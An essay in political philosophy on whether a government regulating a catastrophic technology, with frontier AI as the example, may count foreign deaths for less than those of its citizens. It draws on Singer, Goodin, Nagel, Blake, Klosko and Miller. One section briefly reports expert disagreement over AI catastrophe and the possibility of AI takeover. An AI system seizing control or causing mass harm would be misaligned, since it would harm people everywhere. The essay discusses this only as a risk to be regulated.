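# Whether governments may discount foreign lives when regulating catastrophic technological risk

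## The question and the terms it needs

Some technologies could kill people in every country at once, but only the few governments with developers on their territory have the power to regulate them. Each of those governments has to decide how much money to spend, and how much useful activity to forbid, to make a disaster less likely. Most of the people it might save are foreigners. Whether it may count their deaths for less than those of its own citizens is a question in both political philosophy and cost-benefit analysis, the method officials use to compare a rule's gains with its costs.

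Suppose a private company is developing a technology that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing one in ten people in every country. The company's host country has 340 million of the world's 8.2 billion people, about as many as the United States. The disaster would kill 820 million people, 34 million of them citizens of the host country. Multiplying those tolls by the probability gives the expected deaths, which are 34,000 at home and 786,000 abroad. The government can leave the company alone, require safety tests, demand a licence or ban the work outright. Each stricter option would cost its citizens money, or delay or deny them benefits. A government that counts all 820,000 expected deaths sees a danger 24 times as large as one that counts only the 34,000 at home, and may well regulate more strictly.

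A catastrophic risk is a chance, possibly a very small one, that a single event or chain of events will kill a large share of the population in many countries. Human extinction is the extreme case. Each person's chance of dying can look modest (1 in 10,000 in the example, for citizens and foreigners alike) and may seem familiar to a regulator of chemical plants or car brakes, but the deaths would happen together. A country that loses a few thousand people a year to an ordinary hazard can treat the injured, compensate the families and change the rules. After a catastrophe, there may be no unharmed country to send help and no company or state able to pay compensation.

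### What it means to discount a foreign life

To discount a foreign life is to multiply a foreign death by some number below 1 before comparing it with a domestic one. That number is the foreign weight, w, and it runs from 0 to 1. The total that the government then tries to reduce is

weighted deaths = deaths at home + w × deaths abroad

which in the example comes to 34,000 + 786,000w. With w at 1 the total is the full 820,000. With w at 0 foreigners drop out and 34,000 remain. A weight of 0.1, at which the government treats ten foreign deaths as equal to one domestic death, gives 112,600, still more than three times the domestic toll. Foreigners are so numerous that their deaths add as much to the total as citizens' deaths do once w reaches about 0.043, or one citizen to 23 foreigners. So an argument that foreigners count for less, even for much less, falls a long way short of showing that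 a government may ignore them.

Economists also discount lives over time, and the two practices are easy to confuse because both multiply a death by a factor below 1. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, a death fifty years from now counts for about 0.23 of a death today. The usual reasons are that the future is uncertain and that money saved now can grow, and these apply equally to citizens and foreigners. The rate someone chooses therefore doesn't determine w, and even someone who discounts the future steeply can hold that w is 1. In the running example everyone who dies does so in the same year, so the time discount plays no part. The 1 in 1,000 doesn't measure what a life is worth either, since it scales down every death by the same factor.

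Ordinary government spending is a poor guide to w. A health ministry that runs ambulances only within its own borders may believe that foreigners matter exactly as much as citizens, and that other ministries are better placed to reach them. This division of labour is compatible with a weight of 1. A government reveals its weight only when it could save either a citizen or a foreigner at the same cost, nobody else is better placed to act, and it has to say how many of one it would trade for the other.

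The right weight may also depend on what a government is doing. A state might be entitled to use a low w when it hands out money, but not to discount foreign lives at all when its army drops bombs. Whether that is so depends on distinctions between kinds of conduct.

### Aiding, harming, risking and allowing

A special obligation is a duty that someone owes to particular people because of a relationship with them. Parents have special obligations to their children, and borrowers to their lenders. Compatriot partiality means giving the interests of fellow citizens more weight than the equal interests of foreigners. It usually rests on the claim that citizens have special obligations to one another, or that their government has special obligations to all of them. People also have duties to everyone, which are of two main kinds.

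A duty to aid (also called a positive duty) is a duty to help people whose need one did not cause. If a woman has a duty to pay for a stranger's medicine, it is of this kind, because she did not make him ill. A duty not to harm (a negative duty) is a duty to refrain from injuring or killing others. A man breaks this duty if he tips solvent into a stream and poisons the family downstream. Most people think the duty not to harm is stricter. The woman may reasonably refuse to pay because she has already given enough this year or because her own children come first, but nobody would accept either excuse from the man who poisoned the family.

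Suppose a drunk driver speeds home through a village and hits nobody. He has still exposed the villagers to a chance of death that they had not accepted, even though many of them never find out. Philosophers call this risk imposition, and they disagree about whether it is wrong in itself or only when somebody is hit. A government regulating a catastrophic risk needs an answer, because by far the most likely outcome is that nobody dies.

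The last case is a landlord who learns that a tenant is keeping drums of petrol in the cellar of a terraced house. The lease lets him stop this, but he does nothing. The landlord is allowing the tenant to impose a risk on the neighbours.

The government in the running example is in roughly the same position as the landlord. It is not building the technology, but it has the authority to stop the company that is. One can describe its inaction as a failure to protect foreigners from somebody else, which sounds like a failure to aid. One can also say that a state which licenses a company, enforces its contracts and taxes its profits contributes to what the company does, which sounds much more like harm. The choice of description matters because many people who would let a government favour its own citizens when it gives aid would not let it do so when it kills.

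*Duties to the Global Poor and Minimalism about Global Justice*, by Rajczi, calls this combination of attitudes Minimalism. It is a cluster of views on which people in rich countries have few or no positive duties to poor foreigners but do have negative duties not to harm them. Some Minimalists accept a weak duty of easy rescue, and others reject even that. Minimalists can still accept positive duties at home, for example by favouring a generous welfare state. Rajczi suspects that Minimalism is the most common position among the American public and its leaders, though he admits that there is little rigorous evidence for this and that pollsters rarely ask the question in a form that would settle it.

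### Three views of what a state owes outsiders

Cosmopolitanism is the view that every person's life has equal moral weight wherever they live. A cosmopolitan can still let a government put its own citizens first in some matters, as long as the justification is impartial, such as the division of labour between health ministries. Much of the view's appeal comes from the thought that nobody chooses their parents or place of birth, so citizenship seems as arbitrary a ground for unequal treatment as race or gender. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Justice* (2005) presents this thought as the subject's starting point.

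Statism is the view that people who share a state or a nation have duties to one another that they do not have to outsiders. The political form bases those duties on the state's power to coerce its members, and the nationalist form bases them on a common culture and history. Neither form implies that foreigners count for nothing.

Political realism is a family of views on which states should follow their national interest. Milder realists warn against moral crusades or doubt that states can sustain much altruism. According to the strongest form, states owe outsiders no moral consideration, so w is 0 and foreign deaths matter only when they harm the home country, for example through the loss of an ally or a collapse in trade.

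Cosmopolitans and statists have spent most of the past fifty years arguing about money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013, revised June 2026) traces the modern debate to the American philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls argued that inequalities within a society are just only if they benefit its worst-off members. He called this rule the difference principle and declined to apply it between societies. Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge replied that nationality is one more accident of birth and that the rule should cover the whole world. Michael Blake and Thomas Nagel, defending political statism, answered that such principles exist to justify a state's coercion of its own members. David Miller, defending nationalism, answered that what is just within a nation may not be just between nations.

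We cannot infer from a philosopher's position in that debate how much weight he would give a foreigner whom his government might help to kill. Rawls, for example, left the difference principle and anything like it out of his principles for relations between peoples in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), so a rich people may stay rich next to a poor one. But those principles do limit the killing of foreigners, since they require peoples to honour human rights, go to war only in self-defence and accept restrictions on how they fight. They also require peoples to assist societies living under unfavourable conditions. However, none of the eight principles deals with a peaceful commercial activity that might kill foreigners by accident.

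Nagel leaves a similar gap. He separates egalitarian duties, which hold only between fellow citizens, from humanitarian duties, which hold between all persons. *Global Justice and Two Kinds of Liberalism* explains that humanitarian duties consist in meeting basic needs up to a threshold, and staying alive is presumably a basic need. Miller (2005), in *Reasonable partiality towards compatriots*, likewise defends partiality only when it is balanced against the human rights of outsiders. This does not show that statists must set w at 1 whenever lives are at stake, since they wrote mostly with poverty, trade and war in mind, and those cases differ from a 1 in 10,000 chance of death that a private company creates and a government tolerates. But it does show that statists who defend a low weight in the argument over distribution need a further argument to apply it to lethal risk.

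### Why frontier AI raises the question now

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Very few governments can regulate how companies build it, and Reuters' *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks* describes the United States and China as the two dominant players. The consequences would spread much more widely. In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) expect the countries that build the systems to collect most of the economic gains, and poorer countries with weak state institutions or recurring armed conflict to suffer disproportionately from the harms. They write that these harms could include a large loss of life, up to human extinction. If they are right, the running example understates the share of deaths outside the host country, because it assumes that one person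 in ten would die everywhere.

No world regulator is ready to take over the decision. In September 2026, Reuters reported, Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. For now, national governments make the decision, and they answer to their own voters.

Some of the people building the technology say that it could end in catastrophe. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, told the UN Security Council the same week that badly managed AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told it that the threat "does not respect the borders we defend". Companies have some reason to talk up the power of what they sell, but Anthropic has also warned prospective shareholders. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, it told them that its technology could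 pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that the insurance industry as a whole may be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe. The warning about insurance bears directly on foreigners, because a common defence of risky industry is that it pays for the damage it does, and Anthropic doubts that anyone could pay for damage on this scale.

The size of the risk is much disputed. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that nobody yet knows how to build superhuman AI safely, said in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that the median view among researchers in one survey is "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". Scher was paraphrasing loosely, and he has a position to defend. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks fears of an unstoppable AI takeover are overblown and worries more about a few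 companies or states controlling what everyone reads. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* objects to putting precise probabilities on AI catastrophe at all. It disclaims any special expertise in AI and sees little evidence that current systems act of their own volition, but it grants that criminals and governments could do terrible damage with them and that software need not be autonomous to be dangerous.

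A government can ask how much foreign lives should count without first settling this dispute. If the danger falls evenly, there are about 23 expected deaths abroad for every one at home, whether the chance of disaster is one in ten or one in a million. The probability does affect how much the answer matters to policy. On Scher's figure, taken literally, the expected toll within the host country alone would be 34 million, and even a government that cared only for its own citizens would have reason to accept almost any precaution that worked. At one in a billion, with one person in ten dying, the expected toll is less than one death worldwide, and hardly any precaution would be worth its cost even with w at 1. The foreign weight decides policy between those extremes, where the danger to citizens alone is too small to justify a costly rule but the danger to everyone is large enough.

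## The cosmopolitan case for counting foreign lives equally

Cosmopolitans think a government should set the foreign weight at 1 when it decides how much lethal risk to allow. Their best-known argument starts from the idea that citizenship is an accident of birth. Suppose two babies are born on the same night, one in the host country of the running example and the other just across the border. If the government counts the first baby's death as one and the second's as a tenth, it should be able to point to a difference between them. The only obvious difference is their birthplace, which neither chose. Cosmopolitans conclude that birthplace alone cannot change what a life is worth.

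Philosophers call such a feature morally arbitrary. *The Egalitarian Case for Open Borders* (Hillier-Smith, 2025) holds that any inequality between moral equals that arises from a morally arbitrary factor is pro tanto unjust, or unjust unless something else outweighs it. The paper is about immigration, but Hillier-Smith intends the principle to cover rights and freedoms as well as money, and protection from being killed seems at least as important as those.

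David Miller, in *A Response to Miller on Nationality and Global Equality*, a reply to his critic Nils Holtug, objects that the argument relies on an ambiguity in the word "arbitrary". A feature can be arbitrary because its owner didn't choose it, or because it is irrelevant to the decision at hand. An actor doesn't choose to have blue eyes, but a director may cast him because of them if the script describes a blue-eyed character. So we can't infer that a government must ignore nationality because nobody chose it. That inference needs a further principle about which features are relevant, and nationalists and statists will reject any principle that leaves nationality out.

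Knight (2011), in *In Defence of Cosmopolitanism*, proposes as the missing principle that nobody should be worse off because of something they are not responsible for. Miller had pointed out that disabled people should get extra resources even though they did not choose their disabilities, and Knight answers that the extra help prevents a disadvantage. His evidence for the principle is that everyone condemns disadvantaging people for their race or sex, which he thinks is wrong because people aren't responsible for either. This explanation is the weak point of his argument, since someone could say instead that racial discrimination is wrong because it degrades its victims, or because race is irrelevant to almost everything a state decides, and neither account automatically applies to nationality.

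Miller's objection therefore succeeds against anyone who thinks the accident of birth proves that w is 1. But he accepts that every human being's claims deserve equal consideration, and Knight quotes him as saying that if this were all cosmopolitans meant, "we are all cosmopolitans now". Anyone who accepts equal consideration and still wants to give foreign lives a lower weight has to name the fact about citizenship that justifies it.

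### Singer's impartial test

In *Outsiders*, the philosopher Peter Singer proposes that we accept a special duty only if we can justify it from an impartial standpoint, one that gives nobody's interests extra weight at the start. He doesn't count strong feeling as a justification, because people have felt just as strongly about duties that now look appalling. He quotes the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick's list of those to whom his contemporaries thought they owed special kindness, which includes parents, children, friends, neighbours, fellow countrymen and members of their own race. Most readers today would remove race and keep the others. They need a reason for this beyond the other duties feeling obvious, because the duty to one's own race once felt obvious too.

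An impartial observer would let parents favour their own children. Israeli kibbutzim were socialist collectives, and in the early days the more radical ones raised all their children in a communal house and frowned on parents who showed particular love for their own. Mothers still crept in at night to hold their sleeping children. Stamping out parental love would take constant policing and cause a good deal of misery, and children usually do better with parents who love them. These benefits justify only as much favouritism as they require. The observer would reject partiality by race, because it has contributed to terrible crimes and done little good in return, and the desegregation of the American South suggests that societies can overcome it.

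Partiality towards compatriots falls somewhere between parents' partiality towards their children and racism. Singer doubts that citizens feel anything like parental love for millions of strangers, so the defence of parental partiality doesn't extend to compatriots. He doesn't have to claim that patriotism is as bad as racism, and patriotism may well do good that racism doesn't. Barry, in *Local Priorities, Universal Priorities, and Enabling Harm*, mentions the view that liberal democracies with welfare systems can survive only where citizens feel they belong together and put one another first. If that is true, an impartial observer would welcome some favouring of compatriots in taxes and benefits. It is much harder to see why a welfare state would need to discount the deaths of foreigners.

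Singer takes three other impartial reasons from the philosopher Christopher Wellman. Economic inequality within a society can undermine political equality, it can lead to oppressive relationships, and people feel poorer when their neighbours are rich. These are reasons to worry more about inequality at home than between countries, but they don't justify treating a foreigner's death as a smaller loss either.

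Bernard Williams objected that justifying partiality by its general benefits involves "one thought too many". He thought a man should visit a sick friend out of friendship, not because friendship is good for humanity. Singer replies that people need the extra thought only when they reflect calmly on which feelings to endorse, not on the way to the hospital. Officials drafting safety rules for a dangerous technology have time for that reflection, so Williams's objection has less force against asking them to reason impartially.

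### Goodin's assigned responsibility model

In *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (1988), Robert Goodin gives an impartial justification for putting citizens first. He assumes that everyone starts with the same duties to everyone else, to aid and not to harm, and then asks how special duties could arise from them.

If a swimmer is drowning and only one person is there to help, the general duty to rescue people falls on that person. If hundreds of people are on the beach, none of them closer to the swimmer or noticeably stronger than the rest, they would get in one another's way if they all plunged in, and several might drown. It is better to appoint a lifeguard, who then has a special responsibility to carry out the duty everybody had. She has this responsibility because she was appointed, and she needn't like the swimmer or have anything in common with him. If she is incompetent,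 the others can replace her.

Similarly, each hospital patient does better with one particular doctor than with an equal share of every doctor's time, but people don't conclude from this that a doctor's own patients matter more than other patients.

Goodin thinks a government's duties to its citizens are fundamentally the general duties that everyone has to everyone, and that borders determine which officials carry them out for whom. He calls this the assigned responsibility model. Under this model, a government may concentrate on its own citizens, provided everybody else also has a government able to look after them.

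That proviso is why the model counts against discounting. If a clerical error leaves a hospital patient off every doctor's list, all the hospital's doctors become responsible for him. Refugees are in the same position among states, as is anyone whose own state is unwilling or unable to protect them. Other states have a back-up duty to these people, and it is wrong for any state to press its own citizens' claims strongly at their expense. Priority for citizens is only a means of looking after everyone, so it lapses where it fails to do that. Goodin thinks responsibility is now assigned so imperfectly that priority for compatriots is often wrong, "perhaps ordinarily".

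Goodin prefers this model to the idea that a country is a club whose members owe one another more because they all contribute. Such a club would have no reason to look after a citizen whose disability means he will never contribute more than he receives, and it would have to admit a guest worker who has contributed for twenty years. States mostly do the opposite, and few people think they should abandon the disabled citizen. On Goodin's model, the disabled citizen is one of the people assigned to that state's care.

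Singer thinks Goodin's model justifies even less priority for compatriots than it seems to. In some countries $1,000 is three times the average annual income, while in a rich country it would barely support a family for a month. If efficiency is the reason for looking after our own, it will often be a reason to send the money abroad instead. Goodin would largely agree, since he wants resources reallocated to states that have too few for the people in their care, but Singer complains that Goodin says little about what individuals should do until that happens.

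### When the victims' own governments cannot protect them

The governments of the 7.86 billion foreigners in the running example can inspect food, license drivers and run hospitals, but they can't send inspectors into the company's laboratory or withdraw its licence. In Goodin's terms, they are unable to provide protection against this danger. Their citizens also have no vote in the host country, although the all-affected principle holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it.

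Goodin says that the duty to refugees falls on states as a group, and that no particular state has to take a particular refugee. The host government can't share its responsibility in this way, because no other government has authority over the company. It is like the one person on the beach who can reach the swimmer. Goodin was not writing about this kind of risk, but his premises seem to support this conclusion. Once the reason for putting citizens first no longer applies, nothing in the model would support giving foreign lives a weight of 0.5, or even 0.9, instead of 1.

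Foreign governments can still negotiate, threaten trade sanctions or stockpile medicines, though a large country can do much more of this than a small one. Where these measures work, part of the division of labour remains. The host can reasonably leave civil defence in Ghana to the Ghanaians, but it can't assume that Ghana can prevent the disaster.

For catastrophic risk, the world does worse if every government looks after only its own people. A defender of discounting might reply that this rule is best for the world overall, and Barry says that may be true of trade policy. But suppose 24 countries the size of the host make up nearly the whole world, and each has a company like the one in the example. Stopping a company costs its country as much as it would willingly pay to prevent 100,000 deaths. A government that ignores foreigners counts only the 34,000 expected deaths among its own people,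 so it lets its company carry on. When all 24 governments do this, each country faces about 816,000 expected deaths from the 24 companies, having avoided a cost it values at only 100,000 deaths. If they had all set w at 1, every government would have stopped its company, and every country would have been better off by its own standards.

This shows that general discounting fails as an impartial policy. It does not show that a single government would gain if it alone changed the weight it gives foreign lives, since its own citizens would bear the cost of regulation while the other 23 companies carried on. General discounting does even worse when only a few countries have developers, as with frontier AI, because everyone else bears the risk without saving anything on regulation.

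### Equal weight without identical treatment

Giving foreign lives equal weight doesn't require treating everyone identically, so a cosmopolitan doesn't have to support paying the state pension to everyone on earth. A doctor who cares equally about two patients still gives antibiotics only to the one with an infection.

Knight similarly distinguishes weak cosmopolitanism, which asks for equal concern for all persons, from strong cosmopolitanism, which adds that everyone must receive equal treatment in some substantial sense, such as equal opportunities worldwide. The case for a weight of 1 requires equal concern and some account of when priority for citizens is justified, but not global equality of income or opportunity.

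National health services fit Goodin's division of labour. Contributory pensions have a different impartial rationale, because they pay people who contributed during their working lives, and a foreigner who never joined the scheme has no claim on it. Such duties can add to what citizens receive without reducing what the government owes to anyone else. A father may pay school fees only for his own daughter, but he must drive as carefully past other people's children as past his own. Giving foreign lives a weight below 1 when regulating lethal risk resembles driving faster past other people's children.

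Cosmopolitans can't defend every national budget in this way. Barry observes that rich countries routinely make slight but costly improvements to roads when the same money, spent on clean water or sanitation in a poorer country, could save many hundreds of lives. Most people think this is permissible. The division of labour explains why each country repairs its own roads, but not why some have so much more to spend on them. A consistent cosmopolitan can accept national health services and pensions as institutions and still think that rich countries keep too much for themselves. Anyone who finds that conclusion unbelievable has a reason to doubt cosmopolitanism about aid, but a weaker reason to doubt it about lethal risk. A poorer country with enough money can build its own water system, but no amount of money would give it authority over the company.

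Equal weight applies to benefits too. If the technology would also cure diseases, the foreigners it would save count in full as a reason against banning it. When the deaths and the benefits are both spread evenly over the world's population, raising w multiplies both by the same factor and leaves the decision unchanged. Raising w can change the decision when the deaths would be everywhere and the benefits mostly at home, which is roughly what Abungu and colleagues expect of advanced AI.

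### Are compatriots only a means?

Many people would find the lifeguard story a cold account of citizenship. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler makes a general form of this complaint against views like Goodin's. He argues that valuing a friendship for its own sake means seeing it as a reason to do things for one's friend, and that a theory that treats special duties as efficient devices leaves this out. People who have fought a war together, or argued over the same country for forty years, may feel they owe one another something that no administrative scheme assigned them.

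Abizadeh and Gilabert (2006), in *Is There a Genuine Tension Between Cosmopolitan Egalitarianism and Special Responsibilities?*, accept that some relationships are valuable for their own sake but deny that any is valuable unconditionally. They draw an analogy to living with art and beauty, which may be good for its own sake, as part of a good life and not merely a cause of one, yet worthless to somebody who hates art and has it forced on him. Friendship, they argue, is also part of a good life, and its value depends on how it affects the friends. Scheffler himself agrees that a wife owes no special loyalty to a husband who abuses her, even if she thinks she does.

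If relationships matter because human well-being matters, and everyone's well-being matters equally, then a relationship can't create moral duties by disregarding the well-being of people outside it. A cosmopolitan can therefore hold that the tie between citizens is valuable for its own sake and still limit what it justifies.

Abizadeh and Gilabert admit, however, that genuine special duties can still conflict with duties to everyone, and that we then have to weigh one against the other. They give no formula, but they suggest asking how significant the bond is, how serious the outsider's plight is, and whether the duty to the outsider is to aid or not to harm. In the running example, the bond links 340 million people who are nearly all strangers to one another, and the outsider may lose his life. On the third question, Abizadeh and Gilabert think that some special duties may have no force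 against the duty not to harm, and Goodin notes that states sometimes accept stricter limits on harming foreigners than on harming their own people. These points do not prove that w must be exactly 1, but they suggest that any discount for lethal risk should be much smaller than the one most governments apply when they give aid.

A rule that makes a disaster less likely protects citizens and foreigners together, so the government is rarely choosing a foreigner's life over a citizen's. More often it is asking citizens to give up money or wait longer for a product. Loyalty to citizens doesn't require the government to spare them these burdens by leaving foreigners in danger, just as a man can expect his friend to visit him in hospital but not to help with a business that endangers the neighbours.

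### Does equal weight ask too much of governments?

If foreign lives count equally (w = 1), the host government should be willing to impose costs on its citizens up to 24 times as high as it would for their safety alone. Those citizens might fairly ask why they should pay for the safety of the whole world.

One version of this complaint concerns human nature. William Godwin argued in 1793 that if a fire trapped both your mother and an archbishop whose books had consoled thousands, you should rescue the archbishop. The clergyman Samuel Parr replied in a sermon that our strongest passions are for those close to us, and that morality can't demand what people are unable to give. Singer answers that people are able to act impartially even if most of them usually won't, and that "ought" implies only "can". He concedes that if preaching a very demanding morality made people behave worse, it would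 be better to preach a milder one. A government might use that concession to justify a compromise. If setting w at 1 would make it lose the next election to a party that sets w at 0, a lower figure could save more lives. But this tactical argument doesn't show that a foreigner's life is worth less.

Parr's point applies poorly to officials. Goodin, in *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy*, concedes that impartial calculation is a bad guide to private life, because nobody wants to live like Gradgrind, Dickens's parody of a utilitarian, and the calculations would leave no time for anything else. But he thinks it suits public decisions much better. We need not share his utilitarianism to see why, since officials in a safety ministry have staff to do the calculations and are not deciding whether to save their own mothers from a burning building. The ministry could answer that it may favour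 its citizens because it works for them as a lawyer works for a client. Goodin replies that a lawyer may press a client's case as hard as he can only if everyone else has a lawyer too.

The objection that equal weight requires too much sacrifice is harder to answer. Equal weight requires less here than it does with aid, where there is always another person to help. The government has to control one activity within its own territory, and its citizens can lose at most the benefits of that activity. It also has no duty to make useless sacrifices, such as banning work that will move abroad and be just as dangerous there. Since w is used to measure the danger and not to decide who should pay to reduce it, the host country can ask others to share the cost of safety tests.

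Suppose they refuse, and the only rule that would remove the danger costs as much as the host would pay to prevent 500,000 deaths. The rule would save 820,000 expected lives, but only 34,000 of them at home, so the host's citizens would pay nearly fifteen times what the gain in their own safety is worth to them. A strict cosmopolitan has to say that the government should adopt the rule anyway. Someone who thinks this is too much could cap the sacrifice that any country must make for outsiders, just as we might excuse a bystander from rescuing a drowning man if she would lose both legs doing it. Excusing her doesn't imply that his life is worth less than anyone else's. Similarly, the cap would limit what a country must spend without discounting foreign lives, and a government below its cap would still have to count each foreign death as much as a domestic one.

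## The statist case for putting compatriots first

Goodin compares a government to a doctor who looks after the patients on her list because every patient needs a doctor. Statists think this comparison misses part of what citizens owe one another. In *Global Justice and the Iteration Proviso*, Lecce (2011) makes a version of this objection, which he takes from the philosopher A. John Simmons. Suppose a Canadian supports her country because states in general bring about justice, and then decides that Sweden does it better. She now seems to have a reason to support Sweden instead. Goodin could answer that Canada is the state she has been assigned to support, but statists want a reason based on her relationship with other Canadians.

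In 2006 the average income was $250 a year in Rwanda and about $43,500 in Sweden, yet Sweden still spent much of its tax revenue on raising the living standards of its own worse-off people. Klosko (2009) gives these figures in *Cosmopolitanism, Political Obligation, and the Welfare State* and asks defenders of the practice to identify a morally important relationship that citizens have with one another but not with foreigners, and to show why it calls for the benefits that citizens receive. Anyone who uses the same relationship to discount foreign deaths must also show that it permits a government to give foreigners less protection from being killed.

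### Laws made in the citizens' name

Nagel agrees with cosmopolitans that being born in a poor country is as arbitrary as being born into a poor family (as quoted in the Mises Review). But he thinks people must justify arbitrary inequalities only to those with whom they share a state. Sharing a state puts them into "a relation that they do not have with the rest of humanity" (quoted in Garcia 2010).

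*The Problem of Global Justice* (Nagel 2005) argues that citizens can ask each other to justify inequalities because they are both subject to their state's rules and supposed authors of them. A citizen must obey the tax code even if she voted against it, and officials enforce it in her name. She can therefore ask her fellow citizens why the rules they jointly impose leave her children so much worse off than the neighbours' children. In Nagel's view, a foreigner can't ask them this because nobody expects him to uphold the rules.

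In a 2001 article, Michael Blake starts from autonomy, people's ability to exercise some control over their own lives. Coercion threatens autonomy by taking away options and subjecting one person to another's will. But people also need coercive law to plan their lives, since few would save for a house if anyone could take it. A state can't give up coercion, so it must justify coercion to everyone subject to it, including the poorest. Blake thinks the poorest could reasonably reject the system if some other arrangement would have left them better off. He therefore arrives at something like Rawls's difference principle, but only for people who live under the same legal system.

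Both arguments support limits on economic inequality at home, but neither covers the worker abroad who sews the country's shirts. They seem to differ about a resident guest worker who cannot vote. Blake's argument covers him because the state coerces him like anyone else. Nagel's requires that the state act in his name, and it is less clear that it does.

In *Cooperation, Pervasive Impact, and Coercion*, Abizadeh (2007) objects that states also coerce foreigners by using armed guards to keep them out. Blake replies that different kinds of coercion need different justifications, and that excluding a would-be member differs from governing a current one. Abizadeh asks which difference matters. It can't be the effect on people's lives, because migrants sell everything they own and risk drowning to get across. If it is that a state governs its citizens through law and foreigners by executive decree,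 then the state is using its own lawless treatment of foreigners to justify owing them less.

Nagel faces a similar problem. If a state owes justice only to those in whose name it rules, a tyrant could escape the duty by ruling through force alone. Nagel denies that colonial governments escaped it. He argues that they in a sense ruled in their subjects' name, because they expected subjects to uphold the law and claimed to serve their interests. Abizadeh answers that some still more brutal regime must fail the condition, or the condition would exclude no regime.

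These objections do more damage to the claim that only citizens can demand equality than to the claim that citizenship is one source of such demands. Blake argues that coercing people gives a state a duty to care how they fare relative to others. Abizadeh points out that this doesn't rule out the same duty to people the state doesn't coerce, because the duty could have another source. Blake could reply that nobody has found another plausible source, but he would have to argue for this separately.

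Even if Blake succeeded, his theory would give little help to someone who wants to discount foreign deaths. He treats citizens and foreigners differently because the state encroaches on their autonomy in different ways. But in the running example, a citizen and a foreigner face the same 1 in 10,000 chance of death, and death ends a person's autonomy. Under Blake's theory, the state must justify even a parking fine to its citizens, so it can hardly treat killing foreigners as a minor matter.

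### Security as joint work

Klosko agrees with Nagel and Blake that coercion matters, but he doesn't see why it would require economic equality. He complains that redistribution in Blake's argument works almost like a bribe to win the consent of the poor, when law and order are so valuable that even the poorest have good reason to accept a coercive state without redistribution.

He first argues for the vote, then uses that argument to support the welfare state. To live decent lives, people need law and order, defence, public health measures and a tolerable environment. These are public goods: nobody in the territory can be excluded from them, and one person's use leaves no less for others. They exist only because millions of people obey the law and pay their taxes. Since each person would be tempted to benefit without contributing, the state compels everyone to contribute.

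Reasonable people disagree about how to provide such goods. A country can conscript soldiers or hire volunteers, for example, and it can buy attack helicopters or long-range bombers. Klosko infers that everyone who has to contribute should have an equal right to take part in these decisions, which he calls the equal participation rule. A labourer who works sixteen hours a day, or who never had a basic education, can't make much use of that right. So citizens must provide one another with schooling, an income above bare subsistence, and some protection against the influence of money in politics, though Klosko doesn't insist on equal incomes.

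He adds an argument from fairness for readers who accept his account of why people must obey the law. If others work together to provide something indispensable, those who receive it must do their share, as long as it is worth the burdens it imposes and its benefits are fairly distributed. Because the duty to obey depends on fair distribution, a state that demands obedience must also care how its benefits are distributed.

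Andrea Sangiovanni also starts from cooperation, but he argues directly from reciprocity to equality, without relying on the vote. In his view, people who keep a state running by paying taxes and obeying its laws owe one another a fair return. He imagines a state where terrorists have disabled the police and army but people still obey the law. He thinks they would owe one another the same as before, even without coercion, which suggests that coercion was never the source of the duty.

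These views don't draw the line exactly around citizens. Klosko says that people owe the preference to fellow participants in the scheme, so a foreign nurse who has paid taxes for twenty years seems to have a better claim than a citizen who emigrated as a baby. Someone so severely disabled that he can't contribute at all is a more worrying case. A defender can sensibly reply that duties owed to every human being protect him. But the defender then concedes that the disabled person's claim not to be killed never depended on his contribution, and it is hard to see why a foreigner's should.

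Klosko considers the objection that countries also cooperate to produce public goods. He answers that states usually join such arrangements voluntarily, that the benefits are mostly economic, and that individuals take part only through their governments. But he allows that climate change, disease, nuclear proliferation or global terrorism might make some worldwide public goods essential to a decent life. If providing them required cooperation from people everywhere, it could create duties of redistribution across borders. In 2009 he thought these threats were not yet severe enough.

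A technology that might kill one in ten people everywhere looks like a threat of this kind. Whether Klosko's exception covers it depends on how many countries have to help. If dozens must restrict their own companies and inspect one another's laboratories, their people are partners in producing a good they all need. In the running example, the host can remove the danger alone, so foreigners contribute nothing and under his argument they get no vote. But his argument doesn't justify counting their deaths for less, because it concerns who should share in decisions and benefits, not whom a government may expose to danger.

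### Nationality and a shared past

Some statists think that arguments from coercion and public goods leave out why people care about their country. In *The justification of national partiality*, Hurka (1997) asks, as Singer does, whether caring more about one's own nation is closer to caring more about one's family or about one's race.

In his article on reasonable partiality, Miller puts nations closer to families. He thinks a relationship creates special duties if it is valuable for its own sake, could not be the same relationship without those duties, and does not rest on injustice. Friendship meets these conditions, since two people who felt no duty to help each other would hardly be friends. Miller thinks nationality meets them too, because people who share a public culture and a history see themselves as belonging together, and part of belonging is accepting responsibility for one another.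 The third condition is meant to exclude racist groups, however much their members value them.

A shared national identity supports a welfare state and national self-government, but the people who share it aren't exactly the people a government rules. A Kurd in Turkey may be a Turkish citizen without sharing the Turkish national identity, and an emigrant may share it decades after giving up his citizenship. A government that weighted lives by national identity would have to discount some of its own citizens, which few nationalists would want. They could reply that the state should build a wider identity that its minorities can share. Until it succeeds, though, those minorities need protection that doesn't depend on sharing a national identity.

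Others doubt that the tie between citizens can justify so much. *A liberal defence of (some) duties to compatriots* (2010) considers liberal citizenship without a shared national culture. It concludes that citizens have a special duty to protect and improve their common institutions, but that neither duties of justice nor a duty of favouritism can be confined to compatriots. A nationalist will reply that this conclusion results from leaving out national culture. Miller, in *Justice for Earthlings*, argues that principles of justice are always rooted in particular social contexts, and that national boundaries therefore make global justice different from justice at home. One can accept this about pensions and university places and still doubt that the wrongness of killing varies with context in the same way.

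Hurka's own answer appeals to a shared history of doing good together. A generation that fought a war and then built a health service did so with its compatriots and not with the rest of the world, whereas people of the same race have usually done nothing together merely as members of that race. The argument supports some extra concern for those who took part, perhaps through pensions or help for a struggling region. It seems to leave out newborns and recent immigrants, unless they can inherit a place in the common project.

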